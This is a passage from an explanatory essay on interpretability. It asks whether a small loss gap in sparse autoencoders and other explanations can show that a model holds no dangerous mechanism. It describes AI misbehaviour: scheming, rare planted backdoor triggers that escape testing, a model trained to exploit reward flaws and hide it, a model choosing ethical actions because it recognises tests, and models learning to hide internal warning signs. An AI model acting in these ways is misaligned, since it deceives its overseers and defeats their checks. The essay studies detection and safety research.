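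Beating a uniform guess is a very weak requirement, since even a table of word frequencies can do it. The loss gap also appears twice in the inequality, because the replacement's loss already includes it. With unlimited test data and no features missing from the pool, the limit for Llama would be about 5.29 bits plus twice the gap. An SAE could therefore raise the loss by as much as 5.8 bits per token and still pass, which would divide the typical probability of the right token, after mixing, by more than 50.

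The results at other layers show how lenient this threshold is. At layer 20, the SAE raised the loss by 3.45 bits, and the replacement's top prediction matched the original's only 36 per cent of the time, but the certificate was still non-vacuous once the sample reached 450,000 passages. At layer 16, the gap was 5.45 bits, and no amount of data would have made the certificate non-vacuous, but the gap exceeded the threshold by less than 0.1 bits.

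Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that the certificate's purpose is to test the SAE, and that testing the original model directly gives a much tighter limit on that model's loss (5.59 bits with 5,008 passages). The certificate covers only how well the replacement preserves predictions, not whether the features mean anything to a human. They also recommend using it to find where an SAE fails. For Llama, the early layers did worst because the SAE's errors there were larger and grew more as they passed through the rest of the model. In GPT-2 Small, the layers differed much less.

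A developer could keep the inequality but compare the limit with the loss of a smaller model from the same family instead of a uniform guess. Since the gap counts twice, it would have to be less than half the difference in loss between the two models. The sampling margin would also have to shrink. Reducing it to 0.004 nats, the gap that corresponds to training Chinchilla with 90 per cent of its compute, would take about 170 million passages at the 95 per cent confidence level that the published figures imply. The number is so high because the formula allows for differences across the whole range of 17 bits. Using the actual spread of the differences between the original and the replacement should require far fewer passages, because the two usually have similar losses on the same passage when the SAE is good.

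## What meeting a threshold would and would not establish

If a developer met a strict threshold with every part of the model replaced at once, that would rule out any omission from the explanation that raises the loss by more than the threshold allows. Omissions that raise the loss less would remain possible, including some of the most dangerous ones.

### What an average gap can exclude

The calculation for lost abilities also works for any mechanism that an explanation leaves out. If the mechanism is active on a share *p* of the tokens in the test text and lowers the loss on each of them by *g* nats on average, and the explanation gets everything else right, then

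gap = *p* × *g*.

A measured gap is therefore compatible with an omitted mechanism that is active on up to gap/*g* of the tokens, where *g* is the loss the mechanism saves on each of those tokens. If *g* is 2 nats, the mechanism makes the right token about seven times as likely. A gap of 0.1 nats could then come entirely from omitting one mechanism that is active on 5 per cent of tokens, and a gap of 0.004 nats from omitting one that is active on 0.2 per cent. The last three columns of the table give the largest possible share of tokens for different values of *g*.

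| Loss gap (nats) | Compute kept on the Chinchilla curve | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 2 | *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.004 | 90% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| 0.0004 | 99% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.008% |

A small gap can show that a replacement isn't missing a common mechanism with a large effect. If a mechanism lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in ten, leaving it out adds 0.2 nats, so it can't be missing from a replacement with a gap of 0.1. But no positive average gap excludes a sufficiently rare mechanism. If a mechanism lowers the loss by *g* nats when active, and is active on less than gap/*g* of the tokens, leaving it out adds less than the gap. For a mechanism that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a billion, the increase is two billionths of a nat, which no test would detect. If the model processed a trillion tokens after release, that mechanism would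 be active about a thousand times.

Even a measured gap of exactly zero is evidence only about the text used in the test. If a mechanism is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, the text needs about 3/*p* tokens for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. A test on 10 million tokens therefore has more than a 5 per cent chance of missing any mechanism active on fewer than three tokens in 10 million. Someone who plants a trigger phrase can also choose one that appears in no ordinary text. Trying every possible phrase is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> sequences of five tokens.

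The formula assumes that no other error lowers the loss and hides part of the damage. If one does, the omitted mechanism could be more common than the table allows. *g* must also be the damage that remains after the rest of the model has reacted, because later components often partly make up for one that a researcher has removed. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) lists this self-repair among the reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach.

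For safety, the most doubtful assumption is that the mechanism helps predict the test text. A mechanism that inserts subtle flaws into a customer's code wouldn't help predict web pages, so *g* would be zero or negative there. An explanation could leave the mechanism out without raising the loss, however often it was active. KL divergence measured on the model's own code would reflect the omission, but because it is an average, omitting a rarely active mechanism would still change it little.

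A developer could avoid the dilution from averaging by reporting the largest gap on any single token. An omission that raises the loss by 2 nats would then count as 2 nats however many tokens it affects. The test text would still have to contain a token the omission affects, and the standard would be very hard to meet, since an imperfect replacement is presumably several nats worse on at least one token in a long text.

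### Explaining all the loss without explaining the danger

Some researchers expect scheming to be too common for a small loss gap to leave it unexplained. In typical accounts, a scheming model reasons about its situation on a large share of inputs, so a human-readable explanation of 99.9 per cent of the loss would probably have to cover that reasoning. That conclusion depends on *g* as well as *p*. A model might check for an opportunity to scheme on every input and find none in the test text. If the check never changed the model's predictions, an explanation could omit it and still have the same loss.

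One critic of loss recovered imagined a superintelligent system that acts exactly like a helpful assistant except when it could take over the world. On any text without such an opportunity, the explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" accounts for 100 per cent of the loss, yet using the system would still be deadly. The critic concluded that the measure could detect such a system only if researchers explained all the loss on all possible inputs, since nobody can tell in advance which inputs matter.

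Other researchers replied that interpretability is supposed to explain a model's internals, and a correct account of this system would include a component that checks whether the system can take over. They also argued that anyone who explains a large share of the loss in human terms must have made real progress, at least on tasks like predicting web text. This is plausible because nobody can hand-write a program that predicts web text well, so if an explanation predicts it well, much of its content must have come from the model.

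Arithmetic is different because a pocket calculator can match a model's sums without working the way the model does. For tasks like this, the defenders wanted a test of whether the explanation corresponds to the model's internals, such as causal scrubbing. Researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter, then check whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

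The critic accepted these points and then claimed only that the share of loss explained is a good measure of progress but can't guarantee safety. One defender agreed that even an explanation of 99.9 per cent of the loss, validated by causal scrubbing, could leave out the part that matters. The danger might also come from something other than ordinary training, such as a planted backdoor.

### A perfect copy explains nothing

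The defence depends on the explanation being in human terms, which the loss gap doesn't test. A researcher could replace every layer with an exact copy and call each neuron a feature. The gap would be zero on every input, including the rarest trigger, but nobody would have learned anything about the model.

SAEs and transcoders are more readable than a copy, but they can carry information that their labels leave out. A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* thought SAE reconstructions could carry a lot of hidden information in the exact values of the features, or in features that don't quite mean what people think.

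A stricter test would replace the SAE's feature values with estimates based only on the written labels. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao proposes this as one measure of progress, along with causal scrubbing for whole circuits. He writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones.

### Descriptions that identify without explaining

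Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, explain a model's activations in plain English. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

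Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. In their example, a description first says that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the second copy to rebuild the activation. If the description instead said that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only if the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, regardless of whether the claim was true.

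Anthropic's own tests offer some support. Deleting a single true claim about the input text from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim hurt more if it was related to the text, so a description could get partial credit for a claim that was close but false. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers didn't test claims about what the model was doing. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training, although it should have fallen if the score penalized false claims.

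The same argument applies to the loss gap. A description could be wrong about what an activation does and still give a gap of zero, if it identified the activation precisely enough for the second copy to rebuild it exactly.

An intervention can test that part of the description. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and their diagram showed a feature for Texas leading to the answer, "Austin". When they suppressed this feature and activated one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", as the explanation predicted. Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best available standard, although the features belong to a transcoder rather than the model itself. Each diagram also takes a lot of human work and covers only one prompt.

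Anthropic's researchers recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other methods, as they did in their case studies. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is hardest to follow where it matters most, in production models. If such a model has a hidden objective, nobody has an independent record of it against which to check the descriptions. Researchers have that record only for test models in which they planted the objective themselves.

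### Whether a complete explanation would be enough

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt doubted that even a complete explanation could rule out scheming. He imagined a huge program with variables that people can understand and that respond roughly as expected when changed. Even if each part made sense by itself, the parts could interact in unforeseen ways that amount to scheming. He made an exception for a program with a very clean internal organisation, but considered that very unlikely.

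The size of the program makes this worry more serious. By one rough estimate, explaining a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words. Reading the explanation once, at 250 words a minute, would take more than three years of full-time work. If the explanation described a million parts, about 500 billion pairs of them could interact, and many more groups of three.

AI systems could do much of this reading, but people would then have to trust those systems. Nanda mentions that automated researchers might inspect every SAE feature in detail, though he would prioritize using them for other kinds of oversight.

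A commenter on Gao's post raised a similar difficulty for someone who wants to answer only one question about a model. To be certain of the answer, that person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter thought this was impossible even with plenty of time, because a model contains too much detail for a person to take in.

### Running the explanation instead of the model

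A developer could avoid the problem of rare omissions by using the explanation in place of the model. A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part. A deceptive circuit in the remaining 0.1 per cent would then be absent from the deployed system. The loss gap would be a drop in performance, which the developer could decide to accept.

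The plan works only if people understand everything that remains. An exact copy would include the deceptive circuit, and an SAE might include part of it. Another participant replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it covers. The participant who worried about smuggled information added that 99.9 per cent of a model would include a very long list of heuristics. Each could make sense individually, but nobody knows what might emerge from the combination. That participant still thought the plan could plausibly help if feasible.

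### Useful results with a large gap

Much of the practical value of interpretability doesn't depend on any threshold. Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate this with Anthropic's pre-release safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

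Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case removing it could have caused the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers think this possibility is important to check but don't think it happened here.

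One research team's work on SAEs made them doubt the value of measuring errors. They spent much of 2024 on methods that reduced the error at a given level of sparsity, but couldn't say what a lower, non-zero error would allow anyone to do. They learned more from testing SAEs on specific tasks. For example, they expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place.

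They now think networks have some clear structure, which reveals the main causes of a behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. If so, an explanation of the clear structure could be useful even if it left a large loss gap. They are willing to ignore the heuristics or merely limit their effects, and they don't think making advanced AI go well requires near-complete reverse-engineering.

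Nanda argued in May 2025 that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests were likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, tentatively defining high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wanted to use interpretability alongside other safeguards. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summed up Nanda's position by calling the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

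### The case for complete understanding

In his December 2025 reply to the pragmatic approach, Gao argues that understanding mechanisms matters most when several explanations fit the same behaviour, as they would if a model were scheming. He compares this to debugging software, where printing a few values gives scattered clues, while a proper debugger can expose many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to be very different from current models, so researchers need to know why a safety method works to predict when it will fail.

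Gao points to progress on small models. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. These circuits come from new models that OpenAI trained to be sparse, so they don't show that anyone can explain an existing large model. Gao next aims for an interpretable version of GPT-1, but he concedes that full understanding of neural networks may be impossible.

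One commenter gave another reason to keep seeking a thorough understanding of models. If developers use an internal warning sign to decide how to train a model, they encourage the model to hide that sign. A thorough understanding might be harder to evade and would help them correct the underlying cause. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the emphasis on tasks on the grounds that the research that survives will be whatever beats simpler methods, which may not be the research that produces understanding.

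These disagreements are mainly about where to put research effort. Google DeepMind's examples show that interpretability can be useful without a small gap, but not that it can vouch for a model without one. Gao's arguments give reasons to want complete understanding, but they don't make it more achievable for today's large models.

Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sets a goal between the two in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He hopes for a kind of brain scan that would probably reveal deception, power-seeking and many other faults, but he doesn't regard interpretability as all-or-nothing. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the goal doesn't seem to require a complete list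 of a model's concepts.

Detecting most problems is a weaker standard than vouching for a model. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and an interpretability scan catches 60 per cent of dangerous models with no false alarms. A clean scan would then lower the chance of danger to about 4 per cent, or to about 1 per cent if the scan caught 90 per cent of dangerous models. The scan might also catch deception less often than other faults, because a deceptive model may act to avoid detection.

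### Why finding a mechanism is easier than ruling one out

Researchers who find a dangerous mechanism can confirm it without relying on the rest of their explanation. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* suggests using knowledge of a model's internals to construct inputs that make it try to take over. If the model does try, its behaviour is the evidence, however much loss the researchers left unexplained elsewhere.

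Natural language autoencoders can help in the same way despite their weaknesses. In an Anthropic test, an automated auditor used one to investigate a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. The auditor identified the root cause without seeing the training data. Auditors using SAEs had not managed to do this.

In an earlier exercise, teams also found a planted flaw, and Amodei cites this as evidence that interpretability can help. But Google DeepMind's researchers note that the teams had a dataset containing obviously suspicious training documents, so some could find the flaw with essentially a sophisticated text search. The researchers doubt that this would work on a real hidden goal.

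A positive finding can be a false alarm. A feature that seems to represent deception might also be active when a model writes a crime novel, so its activity alone doesn't show that the model is deceiving anyone. Researchers can investigate further by changing the feature or looking for bad behaviour when it is active.

When auditors find nothing, they have no lead to follow. The model could be safe, a harmful mechanism could be in a part they haven't explained, or the test text might never have activated it. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved 8 per cent of the time after an intervention partly suppressed its awareness of being tested. That result was informative even though the suppression was incomplete. If the rate had stayed at zero, the model might have been safe, or it might still have recognised the tests.

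An interpretability researcher needs a small residual loss gap to claim that a model has no dangerous mechanism, because a large gap leaves room for one that is both common and important. They also need explanations that are true of the model and a way to check rare inputs and interactions. A developer without all this may still have other grounds for using the model. For example, developers can use AI control to try to show that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it had that goal, which doesn't require knowing its goals.
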